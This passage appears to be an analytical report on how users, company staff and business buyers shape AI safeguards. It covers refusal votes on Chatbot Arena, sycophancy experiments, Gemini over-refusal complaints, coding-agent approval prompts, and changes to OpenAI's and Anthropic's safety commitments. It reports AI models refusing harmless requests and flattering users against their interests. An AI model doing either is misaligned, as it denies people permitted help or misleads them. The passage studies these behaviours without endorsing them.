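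Participants in that experiment did not have to pay for the plan they picked. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), by contrast, participants bid real money for a label guaranteeing that no data leak would occur. Economic theory predicted that people who used the personalised AI service would value the label less than people who declined it, since the users had already accepted the risk, but the users bid more. The paper notes that the guarantee removed all doubt, which few labels outside a laboratory can do.

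Both experiments measured the monetary value buyers place on their own privacy. An AI's refusal to help with a poisoning protects someone else, so the same buyers may pay nothing for it. This suggests that users' spending will help keep some safeguards in the market, while others will depend on the law or on a different group.

### How refusals fare in a vote

On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two AI models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Researchers can use the votes to see how people react to a refusal when they have another answer to compare it with. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each between two answers to a single prompt.

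Pasch separated refusals by the reason given. In an ethical refusal, the model cites safety, law or propriety, for example when declining to explain how to hack a computer. In a technical refusal, the model says it cannot do the task, for example because it has no access to today's gold price. Pasch also counted disclaimers, in which the model gives a warning and then attempts an answer. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly categorised 88% of a held-out test set and then sorted the remaining answers.

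| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

These figures include comparisons between two refusals, which makes the penalty for refusing look smaller. Against a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of both answers, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one.

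The difference between the two kinds of refusal needs explaining, because the user gets no answer either way. Pasch suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement on their motives. That is plausible, but voters did not give reasons, and the two kinds of refusal also follow different kinds of prompt. Someone asking for the gold price may not expect much of an answer, while someone asking for an insulting joke can see that the other model wrote one.

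A vote also records only the view of the person asking, even when the answer affects someone else. If a user asks for help stalking a former partner, the former partner has no vote. Pasch warns that Arena visitors chose to take part and may not represent ordinary users. Some presumably come to test what a model will do, and might not want the winning model in their child's homework app.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rate ethical refusals, but not technical ones, significantly more favourably than people do. A company that relied on AI judges instead of people would underestimate how much its refusals annoy its customers.

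### A softer refusal costs less

Ethical disclaimers did almost as well as normal answers overall, partly because they were often compared with refusals. They won 27% of the time against normal answers, which is below average but far above the 4% for ethical refusals. Longer refusals also did better than short ones.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on 480 participants. Participants reacted worst to flat refusals. Among the alternatives to a full answer, they minded partial compliance least, where the chatbot gives general information but leaves out the details that someone could act on. Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Whether the user had a harmful motive made almost no difference.

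These results suggest that if companies respond to their users, they will seldom drop refusals altogether, but will replace flat refusals with partial answers. An analyst would have to code the change as "replaced" if the partial answers leave out the dangerous details and "weakened" if they don't. User ratings can't show which has happened, since a user may be equally pleased with a safe partial answer and a harmful one.

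Users cannot always tell a good answer from a bad one. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinations (false answers presented as fact) than with refusals. Adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale, but average satisfaction across all answers remained slightly below that of a group whose chatbot never refused.

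### Whether a refused user stays

Users who vote against a model's response may still keep using the model. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring whether users leave by checking whether they sent another message after a refusal. The data came from two large public collections of chat logs covering 15 models.

People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the answer, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Kireyev instead used the randomness in language models' output, which means that a model given the same prompt twice may refuse once and comply once. He estimated the effect of the refusal itself by comparing conversations that began with nearly identical prompts and adjusting statistically for what the prompts contained. For one model, Koala-13b, the simple comparison suggested that a refusal made people 21 percentage points less likely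 to continue. After adjustment, the figure was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The analysis includes some models more than once, with users from different samples. Of the 13 combinations of model and sample that gave precise estimates, seven showed a clear loss of between 3 and 17 points, and six showed no clear effect. The largest loss was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with about 10 points for the January 2024 version. Current models refuse differently, so the sizes of these losses may no longer apply.

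Kireyev measures only whether a user sends another message, so his results can't show whether people who leave a conversation come back later or whether those who stay eventually cancel. He also warns that both collections over-represent enthusiasts and testers. Still, the claim that "users punish refusals" is too simple, because in about half the cases where he could measure precisely, there was no sign that refused users gave up sooner.

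A user can also stay with a company and take the refused request elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model this kind of choice. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Their model implies that applying a single moderation policy to all models could increase the proprietary companies' share. If so, a strict company loses only part of its business to less strict rivals, and might even gain from a law that requires them to meet the company's standard. However, these are shares of modelled choices on a free website, and subscribers might not bother to set up a second tool.

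### Flattery, and what people want after trying it

A company's safeguards can include training its model to resist sycophancy as well as blocking requests. Sycophancy is the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. People say they want this kind of safeguard. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI.

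Experiments suggest that users prefer something different when the conversation is about them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their life with a chatbot over eight rounds.

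In the live conversations, participants who got the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported the live experiment and one of the imagined ones, with 1,604 participants. In the experiment added in 2026, the team told some readers that a person had written the reply, and flattery again raised trust and the intention to return. This is a limited replication, because the same team ran it with the same four disputes.

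Two features of the design limit what we can learn from it about the market. Participants only stated their intention to return, although they did so after a real conversation, and nobody checked who came back. The researchers also instructed the live chatbot that did not flatter to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being scolded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

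Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled versions, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance, though almost half the participants preferred one of the other two. People who picked the flattering version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

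More flattery may not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain gave participants one of four versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy first, one with no special instructions, and two told to flatter, mildly or strongly. About 200 people discussed policy questions with their version, and about 200 others used theirs for feedback on emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the flattering versions did no better than the one with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one standard test. Each study had around 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small advantage. If the result holds, a company that makes its model franker than usual risks losing users' approval, but it has little to gain from adding flattery.

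The votes and ratings that companies use to train their models may push those models towards flattery less than these experiments imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of these judgements. People preferred the more validating answer somewhat more often, but ties were common, and the largest preferences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

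A single vote or rating also comes too early to capture a slow harm. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom talked with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the flattering version felt increasingly understood by it, but by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They consistently found the conversations more helpful, so a company that looked only at ratings would have judged the flattering version a success.

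Users who notice flattery also disagree about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects posts about ChatGPT in which some people complain that it never pushes back and others defend its support as therapeutic. The public anger over one flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 therefore came from some of its users, while others may have liked the product as it was.

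### Over-refusal and the Gemini complaints

Users' case against safeguards is strongest when an AI system refuses a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. It seems to be common among the refusals people encounter. In Pasch's Arena data, 70% of ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful. These prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

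Voters were slightly more forgiving of an ethical refusal when the prompt gave an obvious reason for it, but even then they rarely voted for one over an answer. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. On prompts about illegal activity, they won 15% of the time and tied 51%, perhaps because both models often refused.

In late August 2026, Google released an update to its Gemini phone app, with notes that mentioned only improvements from its latest models. Users then complained of stricter filters. They said Gemini now refused fiction containing blood or injury, and one reported that it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) gathers these reports. It also cites the app-tracking site MWM, which reported that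 reviews posted after the update put the app at 3.86 stars on the Play Store, down from 4.66.

This evidence is weak. The article comes from a site that exists to document the failings of AI, and it dates one forum post to both 9 August and 9 September, the day after the article appeared. The fall in the rating is large, but people who write reviews are self-selected, and an app update changes many things at once. A one-star review doesn't show that the reviewer stopped using Gemini, let alone cancelled a subscription. For the map, the complaints establish that some writers and ordinary users see the filter as a fault in the product, but not how many do or what it cost Google.

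Complaints also cannot settle whether the filter became stricter. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method. The researchers repeatedly sent models from OpenAI and DeepSeek the same requests to reproduce texts on more than 400 social issues, and recorded the share that each refused. This revealed policy changes that the companies had not announced. A similar test of Gemini, run before and after the update with harmless fiction among the prompts, would have shown whether its refusal rate rose.

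Only some of the people who run into the filter complain about it. Kireyev's logs include another group, who rarely write to a support forum. In one sample of GPT-3.5 users with many risky prompts, people often kept writing after a refusal, and 78% of their non-empty follow-up messages repeated the request or pushed it further. Message counts alone could make these people look like satisfied customers. Continued use of the same GPT-4o model fell by 7.6 points per refusal in general traffic, but by only 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts. The people most determined to get around a safeguard may be the least likely to leave because of it.

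The splitting rule from the mountain bike case applies here. A looser filter would please both the novelist and the person looking for a way around it, though for different reasons. A filter that took better account of context would please only the novelist. A parent who wants firm limits on what a child can read might accept some mistaken refusals that the novelist would not. Treating all three as "users" would hide the possibility of a change that satisfies two of them.

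### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software. Their users accept most approval prompts, and developers have made these prompts less frequent. Some agents can work freely inside a sealed-off part of the computer. Others use an automatic check for routine decisions and interrupt the user only for the rest.

A high acceptance rate has at least two possible explanations. The agent may mostly propose sensible steps, which a careful user would approve, or the user may have stopped reading the prompts. A developer could distinguish between these by occasionally having the agent propose an obviously harmful step in a test project and counting how many users notice. Measuring how long users spend on each prompt would be easier but less reliable, since an experienced programmer can judge a familiar command at a glance.

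When an agent left running overnight stops to ask a question, it waits until the user answers in the morning. Users who run agents this way might tell a pollster that AI should stay under human control, just as users who supervise their agents closely would, and still turn off the prompt that asks them.

Paying customers may have more in common with the overnight users. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who preferred more automation were more likely to be willing to pay something for an AI agent (odds ratio 1.43). Trust in AI had a similar association, but neither reliably predicted how much people would pay. The survey covered agents for everyday life and work in general, so it is only suggestive about programmers. If the pattern holds for them, a developer guided by revenue has a reason to make its agent ask fewer questions, even if many users value being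 asked.

How to code the redesign depends on what took the prompt's place. If the sealed-off area blocks the deletions that a prompt would have caught, the safeguard is "replaced". If the agent just asks less often, the safeguard is "weakened", even if users are content. Their satisfaction also doesn't show whether other people whose files the agent can reach are satisfied. A programmer who turns off the prompts on a shared project accepts the risk on behalf of colleagues who may not know there was a prompt.

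## Reading the producers: safety staff, product staff and executives

The company that makes a coding agent decides how often the agent stops to ask for permission, and its staff can disagree about this as much as users do. A safety researcher may see the permission prompt as the last check before an irreversible mistake. A product manager may see it as the reason people give up halfway through a task, while an executive may mainly notice that a rival's agent asks less. Outsiders who write that "OpenAI wants" something are usually describing the view that prevailed within the company.

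### What "safe" and "useful" mean inside a company

Bijker used the term "technological frame" for the goals, problems and tests that shape how a group thinks about an artefact. The table gives a likely frame for each of the three groups.

| Group | What "safe" means | What "useful" means | Tests it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | The model gives attackers no serious help and does not act against its operators | The model does legitimate work without adding danger | Evaluations of dangerous abilities, deliberate attempts to break the safeguards |
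| Product teams | Users do not run into harmful or embarrassing answers | People finish their task and come back | Usage figures, trials of two versions on live users, complaints |
| Executives | The benefits exceed the risks, given what rivals have released | The product earns money and keeps the company among the leaders | Rivals' releases, revenue, legal exposure |

Company documents support parts of the first and third rows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, requires tests of every major new model before release, including whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A researcher who applies it could therefore pass a model that flatters its users, a problem covered by other policies.

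The executives' meaning of "safe" appears most clearly in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates absolute risk from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the danger that remains after the company has applied its safeguards. Marginal risk is the danger its models add to that already posed by other companies' models. A researcher testing a model in a laboratory is closer to measuring absolute risk. An executive has a reason to care about marginal risk, since holding a model back does little good if a rival sells an equally dangerous one. But an unchanged model can become "safer" on the marginal measure because a competitor has released a more dangerous one.

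Evidence about product teams is thinner. OpenAI held back its first text watermark after its survey suggested that usage might fall. In 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. OpenAI later said that the update had done well in trials with users but that some expert testers had misgivings. Both cases suggest that users' reactions influence what OpenAI releases, but neither shows what the product staff thought.

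Analysts cannot reliably group people by job title either. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included safety staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They belong in one group on that question, and an analyst would need to separate them only if they disagreed about, for example, delaying a particular launch.

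Whole companies can also differ over who should provide a safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the French developer Mistral last on safety. In its reply, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral treats safety controls as something each customer builds to suit its own needs, because its models are open-weight, meaning customers can download and modify them. Mistral therefore presents as a product feature something the index counts as a failing.

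### What companies publish about safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic present safety to the public. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 25 relevant documents from each. They then coded the 75 documents for what the companies discussed and how.

The companies accept some responsibility themselves, assign some to users through acceptable-use rules, and ask governments to act. But De and colleagues found that the documents leave open who would face consequences if a system harmed someone. Google, for instance, advises governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wants regulation to be "surgical".

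The documents also describe safety as work that never ends. OpenAI writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases its systems gradually and learns from how people use them. De and colleagues argue that such language gives companies leeway for failures. OpenAI's claim is also partly true, since no test could anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of users will try. This account matters for a map of groups because it makes a product launch part of safety work. A safety researcher and a product manager can then support the same release for different reasons, and readers can't tell from the public text that they differ.

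*Competing visions of ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of these used it just once. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and the ethics words seven times. The word "alignment", which refers to making AI systems act as people intend, hardly appeared before 2019 but appeared 57 times in 2022. Research publications mentioned ethics more often (31 of 180), and two of the three papers that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

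Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a language of safety and alignment, but their counts support a weaker claim. The ethics words were rare on the website in every year and peaked in 2024, when "safety" also peaked, so "safety" had no earlier vocabulary of ethics to replace. Raw counts also rise when a company publishes more.

The phrases that contain "safety" are more informative. From 2016 to 2018 they included "concrete safety problem", a research term. By 2023 and 2024 OpenAI was writing about a safety and security committee, and by mid-2025 about "safety checks" and "safety testing". The word had come to refer largely to procedures, many of them required before a product launches. Executives and product staff can work with a procedure more easily than with an open research problem. An employee worried about job losses may find that the procedures don't address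 that concern.

These studies show how companies want others to see them. A company could write "safety" 687 times in a year whether it overruled its safety staff every week or never. De and colleagues left out texts by individual employees because they wanted each company's official position, so they could not have found disagreements within a company.

### What insiders report

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers judged teams by numbers, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. Ethics staff had no authority over product decisions, so they had to persuade colleagues whose targets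 conflicted with their advice, and they took a personal risk when they raised a problem.

Safety staff at the leading developers now have a more formal role. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews each major release and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

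Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

At OpenAI the safety reviewers can expect a hearing, which the workers in the 2023 study often could not, but they have no veto. How much the lack of a veto matters depends on how often leaders overrule them, which we can't tell from the rules. They could still win most arguments if executives fear a written record of having ignored them. OpenAI promises to document the reviewers' reasoning, and its employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation.

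People who leave can say more than those who stay. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. His claim is more interesting because it draws on experience of both companies, not of one bad manager. But people who resign in public are likely to be among the most dissatisfied, and colleagues who won their arguments have little reason to post about it. His statement is good evidence that at least one researcher judged the company by a different test from its leaders, but it isn't evidence of how many others do.

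### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Published commitments are easier to trace than private arguments because each version has a date and outsiders can compare the wording. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework for cases where another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in the same area, including by lowering them. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

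OpenAI reasons that a rival's release can limit what its own safeguards achieve. If anyone could get detailed help with a poison from an unprotected model, OpenAI's filter would prevent few poisonings but would still block some honest chemists' requests. The argument is weaker if many would-be poisoners try only the chatbot they already use, because the filter would still stop them.

The condition about staying ahead of the rival is also less demanding than it sounds, because if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is stronger. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, object to the framework as a whole because it guarantees no particular protective practice.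 A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it "isn't much of a commitment".

The clause did not by itself loosen any filter. An analyst would code OpenAI's filters as "kept" until their behaviour changes, but would code the commitment behind them as "weakened" from April 2025, because that commitment now depends partly on what other companies do. OpenAI presents the new emphasis on marginal risk as a clarification in its list of changes.

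### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which set out levels of AI ability and the protections each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that unconditional promise.

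In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. The levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models.

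The policy puts more weight on a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses the ability to do useful safety research. In a *TIME* interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Firstpost reports that the company gave "heightened competition" as a reason in a statement to Business Insider.

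Kaplan also signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Like the voters who want strict rules but choose a less restrictive chatbot, he could, without contradicting himself, want a slowdown that binds every developer but refuse one that binds only his own company.

Anthropic did keep the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it had introduced in May 2025. It has committed to maintaining or improving them, though some trusted users get exemptions. The company says the old policy pushed it to develop these filters and that they came at a reasonable cost. A pause could have cost it far more, and Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which one careful developer stops while others go ahead, had not yet arisen. Cost alone could therefore explain why Anthropic kept the filters and dropped the promise to pause, and it is a simpler explanation than a map of social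 groups.

Part of the promise remains. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It says it will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In either situation, Anthropic would lose less ground to a careless rival by delaying.

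The commitment should be coded as "dropped" if it is defined as a promise to pause whenever Anthropic's protections fall behind, whatever its rivals do, and as "weakened" if it is defined as a promise to pause under some stated conditions. "Replaced" would be wrong, because the regular risk reports and public list of safety goals that the new policy also requires serve a different purpose from a pause. The analyst should also name the version of the policy, since Anthropic issued three more between April and May 2026.

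Going by Anthropic's own account, the cause column should list the market and the difficulty of the tests. Anthropic also notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law may therefore now explain why such a document exists, but it does not explain why Anthropic removed the promise to pause.

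This case fits SCOT poorly. No group of customers appears to have asked for the change, and most users had probably never heard of the promise. The pressure came from rival developers, who could affect Anthropic's policy without holding any view of it. A map that includes only groups that attach a meaning to a safeguard would leave them out. By contrast, when companies relaxed their bans on military use, a customer was directly involved and wanted a use that the bans had forbidden. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed such bans between 2024 and 2026 and now seek partnerships in defence.

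### The critics' case

The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely take this view, and that some now regard safety commitments from any AI developer as worthless. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected to face that situation. In its defence, the company had always called the policy a living document, and it published both the change and its reasons. But outsiders can't rely on a promise that a company can withdraw whenever keeping it would hurt its business.

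On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI systems while racing to build them first, that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The word "quietly" is hard to defend, given the public announcement in February. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers specifically cite the removal of the unilateral commitments to pause.

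The signatories include safety researchers and critics of corporate power, but also accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and are unlikely to regret the loss of a promise to pause. The wording accommodates them by including the charge that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", whereas the organisers themselves, as Constantin reports, complain that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. Some signatories have also founded other AI companies. The signatories agree that Anthropic does not deserve its reputation, but an analyst should not treat them as one group on that basis.

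The timing of the share sale provided a rough test of whether investors cared about the promise to pause. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If the critics are right that safety helps the company court investors, the promise had a second use in attracting them, and the air tyre hypothesis would have predicted that it would survive. It did not survive, and the share sale still set a record. There are several possible explanations, and the share price is not enough to distinguish between them. Perhaps the company's reputation for safety never depended on that promise, or the other safeguards were enough to support it. Some investors may also have preferred a company that could not be forced to stop.

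### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies also accepted a new kind of scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company has given access similar to that of employees to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

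OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank examiner has state authority and an evaluator is there by agreement. An evaluator can embarrass a company but cannot stop a launch. This may help explain why both companies accepted evaluators after loosening commitments that could have restricted their releases. Safety staff gain an ally with the right to publish, and executives gain an outside observer whom investors and regulators may believe. The product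 team can keep its launch date unless a damaging report changes the executives' minds.

Yet Anthropic has since held products back without a binding promise to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The practice had returned nine months after the unconditional promise was dropped. An analyst who tracked only Anthropic's promises would have missed the pause, but might not notice from its practice alone that the company can now end the pause on its own terms. The pause also applies to general release, so the company could still develop stronger models or use them internally.

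Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether safety staff asked for this pause, whether executives imposed it on a reluctant product team, or whether new shareholders influenced it. The embedded evaluators might find out if their agreements allow them to study how the company makes decisions as well as how its models behave.

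## Reading sales staff and business buyers

Some of the pressure on a safeguard comes from a customer's legal or security department, and the developer's sales staff are often the first to hear of it. They explain to the customer what the safeguard is for, and they can tell their colleagues what the customer thinks of it. Trevor Pinch, one of SCOT's two founders, later studied selling, with a musical instrument as his main example. He argued that sellers belong on the map because they carry meanings between a technology's makers and users.

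### How the Minimoog reached rock musicians

Robert Moog built his first synthesiser in 1964 in Trumansburg, New York. It produced and altered sounds electronically, using separate modules that the player wired together. *The Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer* (Pinch and Trocco, 1998) traces it to a meeting that a salesman made possible. Walter Sear, who played the tuba in Broadway shows, sold tubas and Moog's kits for the theremin, an electronic instrument played without touch. In December 1963 he invited Moog to demonstrate a theremin at a convention for teachers, where the composer Herb Deutsch introduced himself. The next spring Moog asked Deutsch what he wanted to be able to do, and built the first modules in response.

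Once Moog had customers, a young musician called Jon Weiss delivered the synthesisers and taught the buyers to play them, and Moog relied on him to learn what musicians needed. When Weiss took a synthesiser to a film set in London, the crew asked him to play a tune, but the machine made no sound without a separate speaker. According to Weiss, Moog heard this complaint so often that he built a speaker and amplifier into one series. Moog changed the design because buyers thought of the machine as an instrument.

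Sellers also helped define what a synthesiser was. Moog posed his publicity photographs with a hand on the keyboard so people would understand that the machine made music. Don Buchla, who built a rival synthesiser in San Francisco, rejected the conventional keyboard because he saw it as a device for throwing hammers at strings. He later complained that a customer who asked a shop for electronic instruments would end up in the keyboard department.

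Moog's complete systems cost about $10,000, and by 1970 musicians owned only 28 of his synthesisers, according to Red Bull Music Academy's *Minimoog* (2017). Universities and large studios had most of the rest. In 1970 Moog's company introduced the Minimoog, a compact model with no cables to connect, at $1,200. *Mix* reports that music dealers were unenthusiastic because music stores did not sell synthesisers at the time.

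Pinch describes what happened next in his chapter of *How Users Matter* (2005), which he edited with Nelly Oudshoorn. David Van Koevering, a travelling salesman, demonstrated the Minimoog to musicians in the clubs where they played, then used their interest to persuade local stores to stock it. By 1980, when production ended, the total had passed 12,000 instruments. The Minimoog might have sold well without him, because it was much cheaper and easier to use than its predecessors, but musicians could not take advantage of the low price if they had never heard of the instrument and their local store did not carry it.

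### How a company buys an AI system

Suppose a bank wants to license a coding agent. Before the bank signs, its security department sends the developer a questionnaire asking where the bank's data will go, who can read it, how long the developer keeps it and what happens after a break-in. The developer's sales staff collect the answers. At this stage, a safeguard can help win the sale only if the bank asks about it.

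Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) gives one adviser's view of what business buyers should ask. It recommends that they demand precise disclosure of the underlying models, data flows and guardrails. It also recommends reassessing existing suppliers, because an ordinary software company can switch on a powerful AI model overnight in a product the buyer approved years ago.

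Lawyers then negotiate the contract, which covers permitted uses, record-keeping and data handling. It may include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover certain legal costs of the other. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims, provided they had used the products' built-in guardrails and content filters. Under such a clause, a customer who switches off a filter may lose legal protection, so it has its own reason to leave the filter on, as with the air tyre. But because the protection concerns copyright, it gives customers little reason to keep filters against other harms.

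After the purchase, the bank's administrators decide which employees can use the agent and what it can access, and they keep logs of what it does. These controls let the bank supervise its own staff and software.

The developer's account team looks after the customer from then on. Anthropic tells business customers on a help page to contact this team about restricted models and about security and privacy controls. The team therefore hears which safeguards get in the way, and has a reason to tell product staff if a large renewal depends on their answer. This last step is the hardest to observe, because notes on lost deals and messages between sales and product staff are private. A customer's public praise for a supplier does not reveal who inside the supplier passed on the customer's complaints. Company filings may reveal a little more now that Anthropic is listed, but a warning to investors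 that safeguards could reduce sales would not show that they had done so.

The table sets out how a business buyer is likely to see five kinds of safeguard. The entries are partly hypotheses.

| Safeguard | Reason to buy | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and administrator controls | The buyer can supervise its own staff and AI agents | Someone has to store and review the records |
| Filter tied to an indemnity | Cover against a lawsuit | Some useful answers are lost |
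| Filter on hacking or biology requests | A stolen account can do less damage | Security and research staff cannot do parts of their job |
| Supplier stores conversations to look for misuse | The supplier may spot a slow attack | The buyer may break promises to its own clients |
| Supplier's limits on use | Less risk of association with a scandal | The supplier can object to the buyer's plans |

If these entries are right, buyers welcome safeguards they control and object more to those the supplier controls. Forrester makes a similar distinction when it warns that businesses depend on Anthropic's filters but cannot adjust them.

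### Thirty days of stored conversations

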